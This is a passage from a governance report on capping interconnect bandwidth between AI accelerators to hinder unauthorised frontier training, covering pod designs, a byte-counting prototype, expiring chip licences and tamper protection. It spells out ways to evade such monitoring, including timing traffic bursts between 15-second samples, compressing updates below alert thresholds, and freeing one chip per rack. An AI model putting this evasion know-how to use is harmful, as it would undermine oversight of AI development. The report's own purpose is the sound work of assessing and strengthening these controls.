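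With three-month licences, an owner could delay a tighter cap by up to three months. That delay is probably short enough for caps to keep pace with better algorithms, since at the rate Rahman assumes, the computing needed for a given result falls by about a quarter in three months (own arithmetic). The same delay would be much too long for a regulator who had just discovered a dangerous training run. Shorter licences would allow a faster response but create more work for operators, and a failure at the licensing authority could shut down lawful services sooner.

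The power to shut down chips could also lead to increasingly intrusive rules. As a safeguard, Petrie and colleagues propose a permanent fallback that would let owners reject later rules and return to a version that only limits cluster size. But if someone found a security flaw in that version, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

### Pods that can only serve models

Lucid Computing's traffic shaping requires no changes to the accelerators. The design starts with the largest model a pod should be able to serve. The company's example is a model with 6 trillion weights, which is its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The operator then groups the machines into the smallest pods that can serve such a model with reasonable efficiency, and gives them no more memory or storage than they need. Here, a pod is one GB200 rack with 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory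 and 4 terabytes of fast storage. A traffic shaper on the outgoing connection applies the cap of 1 gigabit per second in each direction, and the pods accept data only from the random router.

At one byte per weight, the model takes up 6 terabytes, which leaves more than half of the memory for users' requests. But training a model ten times larger would require at least 480 terabytes, the high-bandwidth memory of about 36 racks.

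The random router is meant to stop a developer from splitting the larger model into stages and putting one in each pod. With 100 pods and each stage in only one of them, a message would reach the right pod once in 100 attempts on average. Of the 125 megabytes per second that the cap allows, only 1.25 would then be useful data (own arithmetic), which is close to the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. The brief estimates that training the larger model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. This estimate, like the cap, comes from the AI-generated appendix.

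The router is much less effective against DiLoCo. All the workers need the same average, so nearly any delivery is useful, and the replies that leave the pods do not go to random destinations. The main obstacle to using DiLoCo is that each pod must hold a full copy of the model and everything needed to train it. At 8 bytes per weight, the brief's low figure, a rack's high-bandwidth memory can hold at most 1.7 trillion weights, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has (own arithmetic). Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. A developer could probably still train such a model across many pods, since the cap alone does little to prevent low-communication training.

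The storage limit of 4 terabytes is too small to hold the 6 terabytes of weights, so a pod that lost power would have to load them again from outside. At the capped speed, this would take more than 13 hours (own arithmetic). A slightly larger disk would avoid the wait but also give a cheating developer more space.

### What exists and what someone would have to build

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari rated limits built into chips as speculative, meaning they are concepts without a clear path to implementation. Limits on cluster size through external infrastructure were rated near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

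The "speculative" rating seems too harsh for the simplest kind of chip-level limit, because Nvidia has already sold chips with slower links, the A800 and H800. But those links were equally slow whichever chip they connected to. The FlexHEG designs require a chip with fast links inside its pod and slow links to all other chips, and no company is known to have built one. The near-term rating for external limits is easier to accept because traffic shapers are ordinary network equipment, though Ansari doesn't describe a particular design.

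Ansari also describes an earlier proposal, which grew out of the Commerce Department's request for comments, to limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside their pod. At that speed, a pod could send a full update for DeepSeek-V3 in 22 minutes (own arithmetic), so the limit would do little to hinder low-communication training. A regulator should not choose a looser limit just because it suits existing equipment.

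The circuit that slows the data is probably the easy part of a chip-level limit. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of circuits that slow an accelerator by restricting its internal memory system. The circuits, adapted from standard designs, needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a negligible number on a modern GPU. They would have to be built into new chips and do not limit links between chips, but a throttle on an outgoing port would presumably also be small.

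Identifying other devices, accepting only authorised updates and encrypting at full speed are harder. For the network-card design, Petrie and Aarne want a processor with Secure Boot and rollback protection, a buffer from which it can read passing data, and encryption at 800 to 1,600 gigabits per second. They estimate that finding out whether existing cards are suitable would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open-source processor that outsiders could audit would take 10 to 40. Their full programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Much of the programme is for verifying which calculations an accelerator performs. A bandwidth cap doesn't need that, so a project limited to the cap should be cheaper.

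How long deployment takes depends mostly on whether the limit can be added to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne think it could happen within two to four years if a firmware update or an added component is enough. If manufacturers have to redesign the accelerators, they expect it to take one to four years to change the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Their goal in 2025 was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything that needs a new chip. Lucid Computing's design could be deployed sooner because it uses ordinary network parts, but the company is still working on a proof of concept, and operators would have to rewire their data centres and adapt their software.

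### When the fast network grows beyond the server

The best place for the limit also depends on how far the scale-up network reaches. In an eight-accelerator H100 server, NVLink connects only the accelerators inside that server, so a cap on the network cards creates a pod of eight. In the GB200 rack, NVLink connects all the servers, so the same cap creates a pod of 72. Huawei and Google already link hundreds or thousands of accelerators in their scale-up networks, so a rule that covers only network cards would allow much larger pods in their systems, even if nobody changed a setting.

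To keep pods smaller than the scale-up network, a regulator would have to put the limit inside that network, because network cards and shapers at the edge of the rack handle none of its traffic. Either the accelerators' own ports or the switches between them would have to apply the cap. On an H100, NVLink is four and a half times as fast as a ConnectX-8 card (own arithmetic), so checking or encrypting its traffic is more demanding. NVLink is also Nvidia's technology, and a regulator could hardly impose the limit there without the company's help. There would be few devices to configure, though, since a GB200 rack has only nine NVLink switches.

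A cap on a group's total computing speed, like the one in the interim FlexHEG report, would not grow with the network as long as it covered every kind of fast link. If regulators set the cap at the speed of one GB200 rack, Google would have to divide a v5p pod into at least 26 groups (own arithmetic). The software that configures the pod's optical switches could probably do most of the dividing.

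## What have prototypes shown?

Researchers have shown on a small cluster that a simple program can distinguish ordinary training from serving by counting the bytes that pass between servers. The program also detected a run that used DiLoCo, though the researchers did little to disguise it. Nobody seems to have published a test that used frontier developers' hardware to try out a tight cap, or a test in which a determined owner tried to defeat a cap.

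### Two servers and a byte counter

The most detailed experiment is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, published in July 2026. They ran it through the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, a mentoring programme, and Scher supervised it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Their calculations are for racks of 72 accelerators, but their test cluster had four.

The cluster had four Nvidia A100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, split evenly between two servers. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers and could carry up to 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. The cluster had no NVLink, so the two accelerators in each server exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 gigabytes per second, roughly a twentieth of the speed the researchers cite for a well-equipped A100 server. It also had no InfiniBand, and the network cards could not read the accelerators' memory directly.

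A small monitoring program on each server read the network counters and sent the values to a database every 15 seconds. It recorded the bytes and packets crossing the Ethernet link, the bytes crossing PCIe inside the server, and a running total of the bytes sent. Using these values, another program raised an alert if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 megabyte per second or totaled more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

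Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the thresholds mainly from the results of their own runs, partly by looking at the graphs, so the thresholds were bound to separate those runs correctly. A harder test would be to fix the thresholds first and then try workloads that weren't used to set them.

### What the counter recorded

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B; a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB/s |
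| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating video | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, and less than images |

For the main training test, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. They repeated the test with Mixtral because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and the two models produced similar traffic. In both tests, each accelerator stored only a share of the model, so the servers had to collect weights from each other before every calculation and then combine their gradients. This moves more data than synchronising gradients alone.

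The text model ran on one server and answered requests with replies of around 500 words. In one comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and serving text averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, a ratio of 100,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated the same ratio for DeepSeek-R1 on a modern rack, but the match is partly luck, because the serving figure depends on how many requests the researchers chose to send. In the tests they graphed, they sent one every two seconds. Their estimate for a busy 72-chip rack is 140 times higher than the 10 kilobytes per second they measured (own arithmetic).

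Images came much closer to the thresholds. At the same request rate, the peak of 700 kilobytes per second corresponds to about 1.4 megabytes per picture, so one request per second would have exceeded the limit. Even at the tested rate, the server would have set off the hourly alert after 48 minutes of sending at its peak speed (own arithmetic). Compressing the pictures more would help, but an hourly allowance of 2 gigabytes is too small for a busy image service.

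Image generation still produces far less traffic than training. The researchers describe the difference as roughly an order of magnitude, but by their measurements it is about 3,000-fold or more (own arithmetic). The threshold could be much higher if it only had to catch ordinary training, but it has to be low to catch DiLoCo.

### The DiLoCo run

The evasion attempt used the same Llama model and text. Each server trained its own copy of the model, and the two servers averaged their changes every 500 steps. This cut total traffic between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic still came in bursts 150 to 200 times the alert threshold, so the monitor detected the run.

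The researchers' graphs show averages, typically over five minutes. If the bursts are five-minute averages, each carried 45 to 60 gigabytes, and the whole run contained only about two exchanges (own arithmetic). That is a short test of a method whose main weakness is its effect on the model over many rounds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the run preserved training progress. They don't explain why traffic fell only about 100-fold when the servers synchronised 500 times less often, and a better implementation might have sent less data.

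Catching the run is different from stopping it. The researchers also propose 1 megabyte per second as a hard limit and conclude that it would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no run under such a limit. Their figures allow a rough estimate:

time under the cap = computing time + bytes to send ÷ permitted speed

Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, ordinary training would take 116 days to send its 10 terabytes of data. The same transfer took about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second, so the cap would slow the run around 2,000-fold. DiLoCo would need only 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes under the cap. If the DiLoCo run also needed about 83 minutes without a cap, it would have taken a little over 29 hours with one, about 21 times as long (own arithmetic).

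The estimate has two main uncertainties. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not give the length of the DiLoCo run, and if it was shorter than 83 minutes, the slowdown would be larger. If the 100 gigabytes is the total for both servers, each had to send only half, and the slowdown would be about 11-fold. Both the original estimate and the 11-fold figure are well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

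A developer who knew the thresholds could also have avoided the alerts. Sending the updates at no more than 2 gigabytes per hour would have taken 50 hours. Compressing them to the 0.22 bits per weight that Lidin and colleagues achieved with Covenant-72B would have shrunk the 100 gigabytes to 1.4 gigabytes or less, which could have crossed the link in 23 minutes without triggering either alert (own arithmetic). The run would then have taken about a quarter longer than normal.

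It is uncertain whether the model would have learned properly with updates every 500 steps, because Lidin and colleagues exchanged them every 30. Exchanging updates every 30 steps would create about 23 gigabytes of traffic, which would take more than six hours to send at 1 megabyte per second, and longer if the developer also had to avoid the hourly alert (own arithmetic). Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their attempt naive and list better distributed training as one of the main threats to the limit. Their result is good evidence that the limit works against someone who runs DiLoCo in its original form and sends each update as fast as the network allows, but a serious evader would do neither.

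### What a 15-second sample can miss

Ordinary training exchanges data in bursts that last milliseconds, but the monitor recorded a flat line because it sampled so rarely. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, someone could avoid the speed alert by timing the exchanges to fall between two samples. In 15 seconds, the Ethernet link could carry up to 188 gigabytes, more than the entire DiLoCo run transferred (this report's calculation).

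The hourly total is a better safeguard because it includes data sent between samples. It still allows 48 gigabytes a day, enough for three uncompressed updates to an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight (own arithmetic). The researchers consider volume over an hour much more reliable than momentary speed, which produces many false alarms. They decided against a monitor with millisecond precision because synchronising such fine measurements across servers would probably require a separate project.

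A hard cap would avoid the sampling problem because it would hold back the data whether or not traffic was being sampled at that moment. This is a good reason to build the limiter rather than rely on alerts. But the cap would have to allow for loading a model, which in the text test pushed an otherwise compliant server above the 1-megabyte limit before it had answered any requests.

### How far the results carry

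The experiment measured how much data a few workloads sent between two servers. The researchers infer that production systems would behave the same way, and support this with calculations and published descriptions of larger clusters. Every model tested fitted on one or two accelerators, whereas companies may spread a model over dozens and divide the work in several ways at once. As discussed above, splitting the reading and writing of text between pods can produce as much traffic as training, but the experiment could not have measured this because the whole text model ran on one server.

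Better hardware would probably widen the gap for ordinary training, because faster accelerators finish each step sooner and so exchange gradients more often. The training runs used only about a fifth of the Ethernet link's capacity (own arithmetic), so even this cluster had room for more traffic. But faster accelerators also answer more requests and generate more images. The researchers expect similar results on newer machines and describe repeating the experiment on them as a low-effort next step. Their expectation seems right for ordinary training, but the margin between image generation and well-disguised DiLoCo is much less certain.

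The monitor was also not tested against a serious attempt to evade it. It ran on the same servers as the training, under the control of the party it was meant to check, usually called the prover. The researchers describe this version as "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could hide a violation without much effort. It counted traffic only on the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so data could have left through another network card or the management network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin present the system as a first step for companies that want to build confidence voluntarily within one country. They estimate that basic monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks to deploy and require no new equipment.

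An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets a much higher standard for confirming that chips are only serving users. Its author would want at least one of the following before being confident that such checks would substantially slow training with today's algorithms:

- a proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or a similar proof for their memory;
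- a complete memory wipe every few minutes, which would presumably delete a partly trained model;
- recomputation of the chips' outputs that leaves less than 0.01% of capacity for hidden messages.

The last condition addresses the risk that a pod could hide parts of an update in what look like ordinary replies, which a byte counter cannot detect. If the 0.01% applied to the 1.4 megabytes per second of a busy 72-chip rack, it would leave 140 bytes per second for hidden data. Even a heavily compressed update for an 8-billion-weight model, at 0.22 gigabytes, would then take 18 days to send (own arithmetic). The author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

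These conditions may be stricter than necessary for a bandwidth cap, since the cap already limits how much data anyone can hide. But the essay is right that a developer who wants to cheat will not label training traffic as training. Lucid Computing plans to let testers attack its traffic-shaping design on a partner's cluster. That should reveal more about evasion than another comparison of undisguised workloads.

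### Moving the limiter to the network card

A DPU, or programmable network card, could address part of the problem with the monitor because it does not depend on the server's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the British engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays, the removable rack units that each hold a few accelerators and their processors. They consider the prototype a success and say it supports the feasibility of interconnect limits, but they give no speeds or hardware details.

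On current racks, a limit at the tray would not necessarily create a tray-sized pod. Each tray in Nvidia's GB200 rack holds four accelerators, and NVLink would still connect them at full speed to the other 68 in the rack. Every ordinary network card in the tray would also have to be replaced with a DPU or disconnected.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports detailed measurements of a related device that records traffic instead of limiting it. The device was meant to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every packet on a 400-gigabit link. A verifier could later use the fingerprints to check whether the operator had handed over a complete and unaltered copy of the traffic. The engineers tested whether a DPU could hash packets at the link's full speed. They used Nvidia's BlueField-3, which has a 400-gigabit network connection, 16 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory.

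In tests, an Nvidia network card could not fingerprint packets at 400 gigabits per second. None of the hashing methods tried on its processor cores reached that speed, and its encryption circuits levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second regardless of packet size. The circuits themselves were fast enough, but each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the circuits and back, and the memory was too slow. Nvidia advertises full-speed encryption on the card, but that applies to packets that pass straight through, and the card doesn't make those packets' fingerprints available to other software.

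An ordinary server with a 32-core AMD processor did better. Two of the methods kept up with nearly the full 400 gigabits per second of live traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. Amodo doubts that anyone would accept a heavily loaded server on every link in a data centre with more than 10,000 links, and expects that some verification plans will need specialised chips.

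These speeds don't apply to the bandwidth limiter, which has the easier task of counting packets and holding some back, without running a calculation on every byte. The link behind it also carries much less data. Amodo's DPU hashed data at 162 times Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit per second (own arithmetic). A DPU could therefore probably both limit a pod's traffic and record fingerprints of what it lets through, although Amodo has not reported testing that combination. If it worked, the cap would remove much of the cost that makes recording traffic at full speed unattractive.

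### Outbound limits that protect model weights

AI companies already have their own reason to restrict outgoing data, which is to prevent theft of their model weights. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a thief who has broken into a data centre still has to get them out. Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that companies limit or monitor outbound bandwidth to make this harder. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic included such limits in 2025 in its security measures for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), part of the company's scale of safeguards for increasingly capable models.

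This is the closest thing in production use to an interconnect limit, but the task is easier, mainly because the company wants the limit to work. Its engineers can choose the equipment, look for unknown connections and investigate alerts, and their opponent is an intruder or a dishonest employee. Under an interconnect limit, the opponent might be the company itself, which has full access to the building.

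An outbound limit also disrupts the company's work less. It can sit at the edge of the facility and leave the links between racks at full speed, so the company can keep training there. It doesn't have to slow incoming data, so the company can still load new models from outside. The weights are also harder to shrink than training updates. A copy at 4 bits per weight is about 18 times as large as one of Covenant's updates for a model of the same size (own arithmetic), though training requires many updates and a thief needs only one copy.

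That last difference makes weight protection harder in one respect, because a single successful transfer is enough. Another difficulty is that a limit for the whole facility has to rise with the number of users. Lucid Computing estimates that a 72-chip rack working at full speed sends out 1 to 2 megabytes of text per second, so a facility with 100 such racks would need to send 100 to 200 megabytes per second. If a thief could use a tenth of that traffic undetected, copying out a 6-terabyte model, the size in Lucid Computing's example, would take three and a half to seven days. Copying the same file out of a single pod capped at 1 megabyte per second would take 69 days (own arithmetic).

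Limits on individual pods could therefore protect weights better than a single limit at the edge of the building, at least against a thief who had broken into only one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think work on either kind of limit could benefit the other. A developer might install pod limits for its own security, and the engineers would learn how serving behaves under them at a scale no research prototype has reached. But the developer would still control the settings and could lift the limits whenever it wanted to train.

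## Could the owner of the machines remove the limit?

An owner who keeps the machines in their own building and controls all the software could probably remove any limit that today's hardware can enforce, given enough money and time. AI chips already have protections that make this hard to do through software alone. But manufacturers didn't design those protections to withstand someone who can open the server, and in 2025 researchers defeated related protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. A limit could still hold against owners who don't want to break it or can't risk being caught.

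An interconnect limit has to restrain the owner of the machines, while most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different threat model from that of most work on chip security. The owner can log in as administrator, replace any software on the server, disconnect the machines from the internet and take a chip to a laboratory. The owner can also accept ruining a few chips while learning how to remove the limit. Chips of the same model are nearly identical, so a method that works on one will often work on the rest.

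The owner of a capped cluster doesn't have to remove the limit from every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. One unrestricted chip per pod might be enough. Over a normal network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, it could send a full update for DeepSeek-V3 in 27 seconds, compared with 15.5 days under a cap of 1 megabyte per second (own arithmetic). A second limit on the pod's outgoing cable would help, because the owner would then have to defeat both limits.

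### Protections already in the chip

Manufacturers sign each version of their firmware with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the manufacturer approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, so an owner can't write firmware that lacks the limit and pass it off as the manufacturer's. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the firmware has no flaws, and someone who steals the signing key, or bribes an employee with access to it, can sign any firmware.

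A signature helps only if the chip checks it, and Secure Boot makes the chip do so at start-up. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on Nvidia's H100 from patents, forum posts and tests. Permanent code on the chip first authenticates the firmware of a small security processor. That processor then checks the firmware of a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip, and starts the second processor only if the signature is valid. This stops even an administrator with full control of the server from loading altered firmware. It does not protect the driver, which the owner can replace, or fix flaws in firmware that the manufacturer has approved. Petrie and Aarne add that physical interference during start-up can make some chips accept unsigned firmware.

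Rollback protection stops the owner from returning to older firmware after an update raises the minimum version number, which the chip stores in memory that can only count upwards. However, Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that an owner who never installs the update can exploit a flawed version indefinitely.

Nvidia also burns a unique secret key into each H100 during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives a second key from it and uses the second key to sign a report of 64 records about its firmware and settings. Anyone checking the chip can compare these records with Nvidia's list of approved values. The keys make it hard to pass off an altered chip as genuine or to use one chip's permission on others. They must stay secret, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another machine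 impersonate it.

### Two commercial limits that failed

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company wanted more of its cards to go to gamers. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had promised a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware, and said users could not restore full speed by installing an older driver.

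The limiter failed within weeks. Bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported on 16 March that the Japanese site PC Watch had verified the failure. Nvidia then admitted that one of its developer drivers had included internal code that removed the limiter. It withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* noted that copies were already available elsewhere. A signature check could not have helped, because the driver came from Nvidia. The company needed tighter control over its releases and a way to make cards reject withdrawn drivers.

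Nvidia later put limiters on most of its RTX 3000 cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, mining programs first restored these cards to as much as 70% of their full mining speed, and about a year after the wider introduction the mining-software company NiceHash restored them to 100%. NiceHash did this in early May 2022, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reported that several outlets had confirmed it. The last version of the limiter lasted only slightly longer before NiceHash recovered 90% of the speed on the cards that used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

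These later limiters probably failed because they had to distinguish mining from other work, while the owners could choose and rewrite the mining software. A bandwidth cap only has to count bytes, so it should be easier to defend. Petrie makes a similar point about licences that switch off the whole chip.

Another Nvidia restriction was much closer to an interconnect limit. Direct transfer lets graphics cards in a server exchange data without going through its main memory. After RTX 4090 owners reported problems with this feature, an Nvidia employee confirmed that the card did not support it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms GeForce cards lack P2P support*. By the end of April 2024, a user in the Nvidia forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* had switched to a modified driver from tinygrad, an outside software project. A reply in another thread,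 *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, confirms that a modified driver could restore direct transfer on this generation of cards.

In this case, the chip didn't enforce the restriction itself, so owners could get around it by changing the driver. This shows that a limit in the driver alone won't stop owners who want faster links. Nvidia may never have considered the restriction a security measure, though, so we can't tell from this case how well a determined manufacturer could defend one. The H800's slower links seem to have held much better at DeepSeek, even though its engineers had strong reasons to want the full speed.

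### Licences that run out

Expiring licences, which would keep owners from refusing updates, can also control who may use a chip at all. Petrie designed a simple version, called offline licensing, to help enforce export controls. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can carry the licence to it as a small file. The design works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that has the regulator's signature, matches the chip's own identity number and has a higher serial number than any licence it has already used.
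2. If there is no such licence, the chip refuses to do any calculations.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which we calculate is roughly a week of continuous use on a modern accelerator. A stolen or smuggled chip would therefore soon stop working unless someone deceived the regulator into renewing its licence. Owners could still stockpile licences, tamper with the meter or disable the part that stops the chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

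The design needs three hardware features: a check that firmware is genuine, rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Petrie concluded from a public Nvidia document that the H100 already had all three. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He also estimated that a firmware update could add the system to existing chips within a year.

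Petrie was unsure how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licences, but guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last about two years with weekly licences (own arithmetic). Longer licences would make the memory last longer, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer. Alternatively, the chip could request new authorisation every time it started. It would then not need to store old serial numbers, but the system would be more complex.

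The one-year estimate now looks optimistic. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering of computation as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. Petrie's clock-cycle meter is simpler than most proposals in that category, so engineering may not be the main obstacle. Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware for the chip, so outside researchers can't settle the question by building the system themselves.

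Petrie's later paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more robust version for new chips. According to Ansari, it spreads the licence check over up to 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each able to switch off essential circuits nearby. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of a single security processor, but the blocks have no shared barrier against tampering.

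### What researchers have learned since 2024

Petrie acknowledged that a firmware-only design was vulnerable to physical attack, but hoped such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Later findings make that seem less likely. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) judged that the firmware checks and rollback protection on Nvidia's latest data-centre GPUs would probably not withstand an attacker with physical access.

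Gu and colleagues examined the H100's confidential computing mode and found that it still exposed some information about the commands passing between the server and the accelerator. They reported this to Nvidia. These weaknesses affect this exchange and not the signature checks on the firmware, so they would not by themselves let the owner remove a cap.

A bigger problem for a regulator is probably that the system is hard to inspect. Most of the relevant firmware is secret, and the researchers had to infer much of its design. When they scanned the control registers (small memory locations that hold a chip's settings) of a chip in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia has not published a full description of what the registers do. If the company added a cap to this firmware, outsiders could not easily confirm that the cap covered every route out of the chip.

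Confidential computing lets a customer rent a machine without trusting the company that runs it, and it gives the customer's protected software full authority to configure the accelerator. An interconnect limit has to restrain the customer as well as the company, and the two may be the same firm, with an interest in removing the cap. Gu and colleagues add that Nvidia's security assumptions do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package.

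In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. SecurityWeek reported that it could extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and that attackers could use these keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from all three companies.

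WireTap, a related attack on older Intel systems, had appeared a month earlier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that it took less than $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes, and puts the cost of TEE.fail at the same level. The researchers who discovered WireTap recommended that networks stop accepting machines from arbitrary owners as trusted members. A regulator can hardly follow that advice, because it needs to trust machines owned by the companies it wants to restrain.

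These attacks would most damage a limit enforced by a program on the server, since an owner could forge the evidence that the program was running. The attacks as described do not install new firmware on the accelerator, so they would not directly remove a cap there. But they show that researchers with physical access to a machine can quickly and cheaply defeat a well-funded commercial protection.

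### Seals and enclosures

Physical protection has to make tampering either visible or self-defeating. A tamper-evident seal lets an inspector quickly see that someone has opened a device, but doesn't stop them from opening it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips, a category that includes seals, special packaging and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. But these measures only deter owners who expect an inspection and fear the consequences.

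Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how chips have been used. But a promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. An interconnect limit is a promise about future use, so it needs such an enclosure if the owner might one day break the limit openly.

O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways an enclosure could detect tampering. A fine mesh could sense a break, or a transmitter inside could send out radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect. These sensors need power, even while the chip is being shipped. Alternatively, the chip could derive its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure would alter it, so the chip could no longer recreate the key.

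The enclosure could respond by deleting the key that the chip needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do, or by blowing fuses inside the chip. A more drastic option is to coat the chip with a thin layer of reactive material that destroys it when ignited.

Researchers have mostly developed such protections for low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving a gap for an attacker. The enclosure also makes repairs harder, and false alarms could be expensive. If each accelerator had one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 would still lose nearly three a day (own arithmetic). Even a good enclosure doesn't stop attacks that bypass it, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or stealing a signing key.

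### How the limit would fare against different owners

The limit needs the least protection when the firm wants to comply. For domestic rules where operators cooperate, Ansari suggests adapting the counters that chips already have, and keeping enclosed security processors for cases that need more assurance. Signed firmware or a locked setting on the network cards would probably be enough. The main risks would be mistakes, as with Nvidia's mining driver, and staff who lift the cap to meet a deadline. New management might also lose interest in complying. Such a firm might well have followed a written rule without a technical limit, so the limit would mostly prevent lapses.

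A large company that removed the limit for profit would have to hide it from its own employees, any of whom might report it, and would risk penalties and lost customers. Signed firmware, rollback protection, short licences and seals that inspectors check without warning would probably deter most such companies. A company could still cheat, but it would have to decide whether one secret training run was worth risking its whole business.

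Smugglers have less to lose, and some operate on a large scale. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. If the chips were H100s, they could perform about 10^25 operations in four months. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, renting them out continuously for a year would bring in about $42 million (own arithmetic), enough to pay for a good deal of laboratory work.

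The black market can also do physical work on thousands of cards. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Getting around a cap might require altering far fewer chips. If the 2,400 smuggled chips sat in racks of 72, freeing one chip in each rack would mean altering only 34 chips (own arithmetic).

Adding licences to the cap would be a better defence than the cap alone, because a smuggler would have to defeat the licence check on every chip. The combination might hold until someone found a cheap way to defeat it and sold the method. Manufacturers could then fix the flaw in the next generation of chips (O'Gara and colleagues assume a new generation might arrive every two years), but the older chips would remain vulnerable.

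A state is the most difficult opponent. It can employ specialists for years, buy chips just to take them apart, and try to steal signing keys or recruit someone at the manufacturer. It can also give up secrecy at any point and refuse to admit inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper, and that chip makers need similar methods to find faults in their own products. Under their definition, a protection is tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the skill or money to break it. Nobody seems to have shown this for an AI accelerator.

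Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence as the standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. This is a more realistic aim, but the limit would then give other countries a warning, not physically prevent a state from training. The warning could still be valuable, since a frontier training run takes months and other countries might be able to respond before it finished.

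### Chips already sold and chips from other makers

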